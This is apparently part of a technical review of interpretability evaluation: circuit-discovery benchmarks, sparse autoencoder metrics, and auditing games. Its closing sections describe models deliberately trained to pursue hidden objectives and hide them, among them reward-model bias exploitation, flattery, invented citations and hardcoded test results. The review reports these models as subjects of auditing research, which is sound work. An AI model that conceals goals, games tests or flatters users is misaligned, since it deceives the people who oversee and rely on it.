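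Results also depend on which hidden vectors a method uses as replacements. EAP's CMD on GPT-2 rises from 0.03 with counterfactual vectors to 0.29 with average ones. The test uses counterfactual replacements, which favours methods that search with them.

### Why exact patching can lose

Exact patching measures the effects that EAP estimates, but it does worse on Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.49 compared with EAP's 0.15. Mueller and colleagues suggest that using fewer examples hurt its score, a limit set by how long it takes to run. Exact patching also tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when thousands of edges change together.

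Removing a component can have little effect even when it caused the output, because a backup may take over. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two people who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it. Similarly, GPT-2 has attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that take over when the main ones fail. Patching the main heads lowered the score gap by only 0.14, while patching the backups lowered it by 0.74. When the researchers held later components at their original values, so that no backup could step in, the effect of patching was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

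Backups can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 is also the model on which exact patching does best in MIB. UGS, which tests many edges together, doesn't score highest either.

### A model with a known circuit

A high faithfulness score doesn't prove that a method found the edges the model uses. To test this directly, Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads each, to identify indirect objects using a circuit they had specified. They followed the approach of *InterpBench*, an earlier benchmark of models with known circuits. They score each method by AUROC, which measures how well it separates the circuit's edges from the others.

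| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, average replacements | 0.78 |
| UGS | 0.74 |
| EAP, counterfactual replacements | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| IFR | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 |

The methods rank in a different order than they did on the real models. EAP-IG-inputs, which did best overall there, ties with IFR, which did poorly there. Average replacements do slightly better than counterfactual ones. Exact patching scores well below 0.5, so it tends to rank the true edges below the rest.

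This is one small model trained on one task. The random control scored 0.44 where 0.5 is expected, so gaps of a few hundredths probably mean little. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) extends InterpBench with eight more pairs of model and task. It trains a graph neural network on pairs with known circuits and tests the network on unseen pairs, so the test holds out whole tasks. The results are preliminary and don't show that the network works better than searching each model from scratch.

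### The 2025 shared task

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their best entry averages each edge's scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask. The mask's training started from the EAP-IG-inputs scores.

The ensemble raised CPR to 2.43 on GPT-2's private test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists this beside a score of 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs, but the 1.85 comes from the public test. On the private test, EAP-IG-inputs scores 1.89 and exact patching 2.39, so the ensemble beats exact patching by only 0.04 on this model. Across the three model-task combinations the team entered, CPR rose from 1.59 to 1.83 on average, and CMD stayed at 0.03.

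Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues changed how a method builds a circuit from its scores. They recalculated EAP-IG scores on resampled training data and dropped edges whose scores changed sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimisation program. Compared with EAP-IG-inputs on the private tests, CPR rose from 2.04 to 2.39 for Llama-3.1 on indirect objects and from 1.53 to 1.63 for Gemma-2 on easy science questions. CMD improved by 0.01 in a few cases, but for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions, CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs.

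The third team, Nicolò Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. They got a CPR of 2.24 on GPT-2 but only 0.35 on Qwen-2.5, close to random.

These results are weak evidence for a general ranking. MIB has 11 combinations of model and task in this track. Nikankin's team covered nine of them, and the other two teams covered three each. No team submitted results for the difficult science questions or the model with the known circuit.

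### What held-out inputs cost

Comparing the public and private scores of EAP-IG-inputs shows whether its circuits depend on particular test inputs.

| Task and model | CPR, public | CPR, private | CMD, public | CMD, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 1.63 | 1.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 | 3.20 | 3.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
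| Indirect object, Llama-3.1 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Easy science, Llama-3.1 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Hard science, Llama-3.1 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Scores barely drop when the prompts use new names and objects. The public test sentences also use names that don't occur in training, so memorising names wouldn't raise a circuit's score in either column. Circuits have little room to memorise anyway, unlike the flexible maps in the Pythia experiments, because a circuit can only keep or drop each edge for all prompts.

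The hard science questions are the exception, as all four EAP and EAP-IG variants that Mueller and colleagues ran on them fell to a CPR of about 0.3, close to random. The variants' CMD hardly changed, so the private questions don't seem to be harder. A fault in how the private CPR was produced may be a more likely cause than poor generalisation.

### When a circuit outperforms the model

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, took first place on the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. Their method learns one score $s_i$ per edge or component:

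1. Draw a random circuit size $k$.
2. Give each component a weight $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c)$, with $c$ chosen so that the weights add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each component's output replaced by a blend, in which the original has weight $\alpha_i$ and the counterfactual has weight $1 - \alpha_i$.
4. Adjust the scores to widen the gap between the right and the wrong answer.

Because $k$ changes at every step, one training run produces a ranking for all circuit sizes, and each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones.

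A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, these circuits favour the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model. They boost the behaviour impressively, but they don't show how the model normally behaves. Arora and colleagues point out that faithfulness has no upper limit, so a large overshoot at one circuit size can hide failures at others.

They also criticise the weight that CPR gives to large circuits. Half of the score comes from circuits with more than half of the edges, and only a tenth comes from circuits with less than 10%. Random circuits get almost all of their 0.25 from the largest sizes, as the circuit grows to include the whole model. CMD has the same problem. A method whose circuits do nothing with up to 5% of the edges and match the model perfectly with 10% or more would get a CMD of 0.07, better than most scores on multiple choice.

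Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of the overshoot by comparing the Matryoshka circuits that Arora's team released with circuits from their own method, JuntaLearner. The comparison covered 12 combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately. JuntaLearner replaces sets of components together and learns which sets matter most, starting with large sets and moving to small ones. Its average CMD works out at about 0.24 and Matryoshka's at about 0.92, which is worse than the roughly 0.7 that random edges score in MIB. Matryoshka's poor CMD is unsurprising because its training maximised the answer gap.

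Vaidyanathan and colleagues also used a score that caps faithfulness at 1 and gives small circuits more weight. Matryoshka still beat JuntaLearner on this score because its circuits recover the behaviour at smaller sizes, so the overshoot doesn't account for all of its success.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, a method that changes the rules for passing gradients back through the network. RelP had the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second-best on the other two.

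### Does removing the circuit stop the behaviour?

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is enough for a task, but not whether the model needs it, since other components might do the same job. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also replace the circuit and leave the rest of the model alone. They call the lost performance "kill". Their "net" score subtracts from kill the average damage that the same replacement does to other tasks, because a circuit isn't specific to indirect objects if replacing it disables every task.

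One comparison of methods for ranking attention heads covered 15 combinations of three models and five tasks, using the score that favours small circuits. JuntaLearner with one configuration per model scored 0.65 on kill and 0.48 on net. Exact patching of single heads scored 0.64 and 0.47, and Matryoshka scored 0.55 and 0.36. Exact patching therefore remains a strong baseline when there are only a few hundred or a thousand heads to test, rather than a vast number of edges. JuntaLearner's main advantage is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B it took about 15 minutes, while exact patching took 97.

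### Can faithfulness choose the wrong circuit?

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is also the better one. They measured faithfulness on one set of prompts by how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the model's. On a second, held-out set, they measured how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model. Among circuits from four discovery methods on four well-studied tasks, the more faithful circuit matched the model's held-out answers less often in 13% to 24% of pairs.

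Some disagreement is expected because two circuits can give different probabilities but the same answers. The losses were also often small. When the researchers made their own circuits by editing a published one for indirect objects, the circuit wrongly ranked higher agreed with the model 2.75 percentage points less often on average. But the error rate depended heavily on the replacement values. For a task that compares years, faithfulness ranked the wrong circuit higher in 4% of pairs when the replaced edges carried values from other prompts, and in 53% when they carried zeros. MIB's counterfactual replacements are closer to values from other prompts than to zeros.

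Geng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the replacements, which give the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. In 100 selected cases where selecting by faithfulness repeatedly led to the wrong choice, restoring some of the model's original signals reversed that choice in 96.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that an average over prompts can also hide failures on individual ones. But agreement on a single prompt is weak evidence that a circuit captures the model's real computation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes how a circuit with ten edges can match the model on one prompt by coincidence, then match it less well on that prompt as added edges bring the circuit closer to the model's real computation.

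MIB's score gap also measures only how strongly a circuit favors the right answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) instead compares the circuit's answers with the model's, including the wrong ones. If GPT-2 wrongly answers "Tom", a circuit that gives the correct answer, "Ann", explains GPT-2 less well than one that also answers "Tom".

Even a circuit that passes all these tests may not be the only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that several discovery methods, including EAP, can each find multiple good circuits for the same task with little overlap. A high MIB score is therefore evidence that a set of edges is enough to carry out the task, but not that the model relies only on those edges.

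## Can benchmarks tell a better sparse autoencoder from a worse one?

SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, can distinguish designs that differ a lot, but most of its metrics can't reliably distinguish variants of one design, which is the comparison SAE designers usually need. Chanin, who helped write the SAEBench paper and audited its metrics in May 2026, advises against using two of the metrics at all.

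### What SAEBench measures

Researchers used to judge a new SAE mainly by how accurately it reconstructs hidden vectors at a given sparsity (the average number of active features per token). Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE could do perfectly on this measure and still explain nothing. With an unlimited dictionary, it could give every possible hidden vector its own feature and reconstruct each one perfectly with one active feature per token.

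They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The dictionaries have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and all the SAEs learned from the same text in the same order. Eight metrics score each SAE:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the hidden vector |
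| Automated interpretability | how well a language model can use a feature's description to pick out the passages that activate it |
| Sparse probing | how well one or a few features detect a concept |
| Feature absorption | how often a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over |
| Unlearning | how far suppressing some features lowers accuracy on questions about dangerous biology without harming other subjects |
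| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether deleting a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether deleting the features for one class harms that class's probe more than the others |
| RAVEL | whether swapping features changes one fact about an entity and leaves the rest alone |

Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as recognising a text's language or the profession in a biography. Much as Kantamneni and colleagues did, the researchers fit a probe for each task to the $k$ features that best separate positive from negative examples. They train each probe on 4,000 texts and test it on 1,000. High accuracy with $k = 1$ means a single feature matches the concept well.

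Feature absorption is a side effect of sparsity. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE with 300 features, one of which responds to female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature responds to the same words except "Lily", which has its own feature. Suppose the hidden vector for "Lily" is $f + l$, where $f$ stands for "female" and $l$ for whatever is particular to Lily. Separate features for $f$ and $l$ would both have to be active, but a single feature in the direction $f + l$ reconstructs the vector equally well and lets the female feature stay at zero. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows that this also happens in SAEs that keep only the largest activations instead of penalizing them.

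To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues use spelling, where the right answer is never in doubt:

1. Train an ordinary probe to find the direction for "starts with S" in the hidden vectors.
2. Find the SAE feature, or the few features, that best detect an initial S.
3. For each test word the probe gets right, add up how much these main features contribute along the probe's direction ($M$), and how much other features contribute ($A$).

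If the main features supply less than the hidden vector itself contains along that direction, the word's absorption score is

$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

and otherwise it is 0. Suppose the hidden vector for "short" has 10 units along the direction. The main feature supplies 2 and a feature for the word "short" supplies 6, so the score is 6/8 = 0.75.

SCR starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. Its training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so it can use gender to predict profession. The researchers delete the $N$ features that matter most to a gender probe, then test the classifier on a set with all four combinations:

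$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{a_{\text{deleted}} - a_{\text{biased}}}{a_{\text{fair}} - a_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{biased}}$ and $a_{\text{deleted}}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after the deletion, and $a_{\text{fair}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If the deletion raises accuracy from 65% to 80% and the fair classifier gets 95%, SCR is 0.5.

### Better reconstruction, worse features

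Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to prevent absorption. It trains nested dictionaries together, for example the first 2,048 features, the first 8,192 and all 32,768. Each one has to reconstruct the hidden vector without help from the features outside it. If $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat h_m \rVert_2^2$$

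plus a term that keeps features from falling out of use. If the female feature is among the first 2,048 and the Lily feature is not, the smallest dictionary can reconstruct "Lily" well only if the female feature responds to it. The extra requirement makes the full reconstruction slightly worse.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B. With the largest dictionaries and fewer than 100 active features, BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, came first on reconstruction and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth. But with 40 to 200 active features, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The project's web page lists them as best on only four, and nearly best on sparse probing. They led by 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption got worse in all the other designs and SCR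 got worse in most of them, while Matryoshka SAEs improved on SCR and got only slightly worse on absorption.

The Matryoshka design does best on most of the practical tests, but a ranking by reconstruction would not have put it first. Similarly, the original ReLU design reconstructs worst but has the best single-feature probes when more than 200 features are active. Matryoshka's lead on SCR doesn't appear on Pythia-160M, however, and the design often has no advantage with more than 200 active features.

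The practical metrics can mislead as well. A December 2024 version of SAEBench found relatively little absorption in ReLU SAEs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, the same design had the most absorption of any design. They believe the early SAEs scored well because many of their features were dead, meaning they never activated, and a dead "Lily" feature can't activate in place of the female feature.

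### How much does a score vary by chance?

Chanin audited five of the eight metrics, leaving out absorption and unlearning and using reconstruction only for comparison. The audit also covers sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing based on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.

To measure noise, Chanin scored one public SAE from GemmaScope five times with different random seeds. The SAE stayed the same, so any variation comes from the metric. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, two SAEs scored once each have to differ by more than

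$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor 2.78 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
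| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |

With 10 features deleted, TPP averages 0.025 and the formula gives a threshold of 0.039, so an SAE with an average score could more than double it and still not be measurably better.

### Data with known features

Low noise isn't enough, since a metric that gave every SAE 0.8 would have no noise at all. To check whether a metric tracks quality, one needs SAEs whose quality is known. Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* (February 2026) for this purpose. It replaces the language model with a program that produces artificial hidden vectors:

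$$h = \sum_i c_i\,d_i + b$$

The $d_i$ are 16,384 known directions in a space of 768 dimensions, $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is usually zero, and $b$ is a constant. About 34 features are active at a time. Most features are rare, though some are common, and they are weakly correlated. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent are never active together.

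The SAEs under test have 4,096 features, because real SAEs also have fewer features than the models they describe. Two scores measure how well they recover the true features. The first pairs each SAE direction $w_j$ with a different true direction $d_i$ and averages $|w_j \cdot d_i|$, so 1 means perfect recovery. The second is the F1 score of each SAE feature as a detector of the true feature it matches best.

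*SynthSAEBench* reproduces several findings from language models. Matryoshka SAEs recover the features best despite poor reconstruction, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs are nearly tied. When more features are active, SAEs miss fewer true features but produce more false positives. Supervised probes also beat every SAE. This agreement makes the artificial data more credible, although its family trees presumably favour the Matryoshka design. The ranking can also change with the settings, as when active features varied more in strength and the standard ReLU design recovered the directions best.

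The benchmark also exposed a problem with Matching Pursuit SAEs, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes. An ordinary SAE computes all its activations in one step. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the feature that fits best, subtracts it, and looks for the best fit to the remainder $r$:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (w \cdot r_t)\,w$$

Suppose the hidden vector is (5, 5) and the dictionary contains the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The first direction scores 7 and the second 5, so the SAE picks the first and subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The second direction scores only 0.8 on this remainder.

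Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct better than all the other designs but recover the true features poorly. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the true directions overlap more, and the other designs reconstruct less accurately, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct more accurately while their recovery gets worse. They apparently use the accidental overlaps to fit each vector without learning the true features that make it up. On real language models, where nobody can measure recovery, the good reconstruction would have looked like progress. The input-by-input search that *Stop Probing, Start Coding* proposes may have the same problem.

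### Do the metrics track the truth?

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, with five designs and seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of three metrics. The table shows how well each metric's ranking of the SAEs agrees with the ranking by recovered directions. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The settings are 1, 4 and 16 features for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 deleted features for the other two metrics.

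| Metric | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At its usual setting of 10 deleted features, TPP's ranking of SAEs is unrelated to their quality. Its correlation with quality is higher (0.42) on tasks about rare features that the SAEs are too small to include, where a good metric should show no relationship. SCR works moderately well with 10 deleted features, but with 500 it ranks SAEs in roughly the reverse order of quality. Even with 10, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On three variants of the data, with only five trained SAEs each, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

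The fixed number of deletions is probably part of the problem. In a perfect SAE, gender might be a single feature, so deleting the 500 features most associated with gender would also remove 499 others, some of which may encode profession. If an SAE spreads gender over hundreds of features, the same deletion removes fewer unrelated ones. Both metrics also use only two datasets and a classifier whose training settings affect the results. When Chanin changed the batch size for training SCR's classifier from 16 to 64, the correlation at 10 deletions fell from 0.79 to 0.54 in a slightly larger group of SAEs.

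Sae-probes avoids these weaknesses. It deletes nothing, averages over 113 datasets, and chooses the strength of each probe's penalty by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-back parts of the training data. Chanin's evidence that it tracks the true quality of SAEs is indirect, though, because the synthetic test used a generic form of sparse probing. That form also separates SAEs poorly at high accuracy. With 16 features, almost every trained SAE detected single known features with over 99% accuracy, although their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

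Tests on deliberately broken SAEs show that the probing metrics miss other flaws too. Chanin took a working GemmaScope SAE and shuffled its decoder, so every feature kept its activations but got another feature's decoder direction. A second control had random weights.

| Metric | Working SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
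| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features deleted | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The top three metrics use only the activations, so they can't detect when every direction is wrong. Choosing an SAE for steering by its probing score could therefore yield one with useless directions. Random weights also score surprisingly well, so a probing accuracy of 0.75 is close to the random-weight baseline. SCR and TPP can distinguish a working SAE from a broken one, but they fail to rank SAEs that all work.

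### Early against late, and twins against each other

An SAE should get better as it trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. The probing metrics, automated interpretability and RAVEL's Disentangle score rose, but TPP and SCR fell in all four SAEs when 50 or more features were deleted. When 10 were deleted, SCR still fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Karvonen and colleagues had reported in 2024 that their metrics rise on average during training. Both results may be right, because most of the improvement they saw came within the first 50 million tokens, and Chanin calculated these trends from 100 million tokens onwards.

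For each measure, Chanin then divided the differences between the four SAEs' average scores by how much each score varied randomly between checkpoints. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Reconstruction error is therefore the most precise measure in the suite, but the Matching Pursuit SAEs show that it can be badly misleading.

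A harder test used four Matryoshka SAEs that differ in one training setting, the number of nested dictionaries drawn at each step. Chanin trained each variant three times from different random starts. Only seven of 34 scores showed a clear difference between the variants, and four of those seven measure reconstruction or the share of live features. The other three were two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's Disentangle. For sparse probing with one feature, the variant explained 5% of the variation in scores and the random start explained 71%. The average correlation between different metrics' rankings of these four SAEs was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs.

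The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs only a little. The TPP result should not count, but the SCR result used 20 deletions, a setting at which SCR still agreed with the ground truth in the main synthetic test. Matryoshka SAEs also lead on RAVEL and sparse probing, which are sounder metrics, and *SynthSAEBench* measured their better recovery directly.

### Automated interpretability

Researchers often compare automated interpretability scores across papers, and each paper makes its own choices of text, examples and language model. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied these choices one at a time on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They then calculated how far individual features keep their scores:

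$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within a feature}}$$

The value is 1 if every feature gets the same score in every run and about 0 if a feature's score in one run does not help predict its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. In the table, "detection" means picking out passages that activate the feature, much as in SAEBench, and "simulation" means predicting its activation on every token.

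| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description hardly changes how the features rank, but drawing new examples from the same texts changes the ranking almost completely. The top ten features from two draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict. A researcher who studies only the "most interpretable" features of an SAE may therefore be studying a random sample. Some of the effect of changing the texts themselves is legitimate, since a feature for computer code has little to respond to on Wikipedia.

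Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the SAE's design explained at most 11% of the variation in scores, while the random draw alone explained 59% for simulation on Pythia. Designs can still be compared, because these percentages describe single features, and chance variation mostly cancels out in an average over many. SAEBench scores each feature on only 14 passages but averages over 1,000 features, so its overall score varies by only 0.5% between runs, according to Chanin.

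Averages from different pipelines are harder to compare. On Pythia, the mean simulation score of a single SAE ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the collection of texts. With the pipeline fixed, the largest gap between two designs on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations. This gap was in the simulation score, and the same two designs were level on a related score. The study used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, so scores may be more or less stable in other set-ups.

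### Small leads and large gaps

A lead of 0.005 on sae-probes or 0.02 on SCR is no evidence that one SAE is better than another. A lead above Chanin's threshold shows that a particular SAE scores higher, but not that its design is better, because another SAE of the same design trained from a different random seed might score lower. To show that a design is better, researchers would have to train several SAEs of each design and compare their average scores. Many published improvements to SAEs rest on weaker evidence than this, and noise in the scores may also have hidden real improvements.

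Random noise does not explain the large gaps between SAEs and supervised methods, because it would not favour the supervised methods every time. On SAEBench's version of RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with supervised features, while the GemmaScope SAE in Chanin's test averaged 0.71. The supervised features had more training, but the gap is about 40 times the smallest reliable difference. Supervised detectors also beat labelled SAE features by a wide margin on AxBench, which uses none of SAEBench's metrics. *SynthSAEBench* finds a gap in the same direction on data where the right answers are known. A bias common to all the tests, such as their reliance on concepts chosen in advance, could still explain the gaps, and rescoring SAEs with new seeds can't reveal it.

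These gaps apply to current SAEs. If designers have been choosing between variants partly by chance, the same methods may be able to produce better SAEs.

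## Do the methods help an investigator learn something new about a model?

In all the tests so far, the target is specified in advance, whether it is baseball, a city's continent or a carried 1. Someone who suspects that a model has a hidden problem usually can't specify it in advance. SAEs should have an advantage here, because they produce a list of features without being given a target. But they have rarely helped, and prompting or searching the training data has usually worked better. Newer tools that describe a model's internal vectors in words have sometimes helped with models trained to hide something, but not with behaviour that arose naturally.

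Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks in which a concept is the input, such as making the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, from tasks in which it is the output, such as finding which concepts predict whether readers click on a headline. In the second kind, the answer may be an ordinary idea, such as surprise, as long as the researcher couldn't have named it beforehand. An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts, but a language model can also propose candidates, so SAEs still need to outperform that baseline.

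### The auditing game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published an experiment in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. SAEs were one of several techniques available.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its objective:

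1. It trained on text that included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. The paper lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which are the models that score answers during training. One is a preference for recipes with chocolate, and another is an aversion to advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

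To win this version of the game, an investigator who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe must also show the model has learned that such behaviors are known errors of reward models.

In a follow-up study, Trenton Bricken and colleagues, including Marks and Treutlein, replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The first SAE may therefore have served as an indirect way to search the training data, with a feature that led the agent to the incriminating texts. Marks listed semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning and requires no access to hidden vectors, as a strong baseline in the original game.

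Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an SAE trained only on generic text, but the SAE did not reliably raise the agents' success rate in any set-up. It had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. Agents that could search only the text from step 1 often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from step 2 did worse, because they expected the problem to come from that data.

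The same team also tested its own tool, a natural-language autoencoder. One language model, $V$, turns a hidden vector into a written description, and another, $R$, turns the description back into a vector. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert_2^2$$

so a description scores well if it contains enough information to rebuild the vector. Agents with this tool found the objective in some runs without any access to training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and descriptions of the answer's hidden vectors mentioned known biases of reward models.

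The success rate was still low. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary by Dubach (2026), puts it at 12% to 15%, four to five times the baselines. The descriptions also contain invented details, and a version trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. $V$ starts as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contain what that model learned from the Oxford documents. An auditor can legitimately use that knowledge, but a description may then reflect it as well as the hidden vector.

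### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench extends the game from one model to 56, all versions of Llama-3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into some models with chats that demonstrate it and into others with documents that describe it. They then used two kinds of training to stop the models from admitting to the behaviour.

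The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if another model judges that any of them describes the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times for each target and tool.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
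| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the target continue a text outside the chat format, and prefilling forces the target to start its answer with chosen words. In the top three rows, a second model writes many varied prompts for each tool, and none of these three tools uses hidden vectors.

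The five internal tools were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about hidden vectors. On average, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing it. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

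The strongest evidence for SAEs comes from a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, which showed features related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools. The team had developed its tools on 12 models, including this one, so this result is not a held-out test of them.

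A tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One target model writes fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE returned features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. Agents also ignored tools, and in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never used it. A tool's score on a separate test, such as detection, is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help an investigation.

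### Can stronger agents use an SAE?

A more capable investigator might get more out of the same features. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on 20 tasks with SAEs for Gemma-2-9B. In each task, the agent is given the name of a concept, such as Portuguese, cats or clinical symptoms, and has to find the best feature for it among 131,072. This is easier than an audit because the agent already knows the concept and only has to find the feature.

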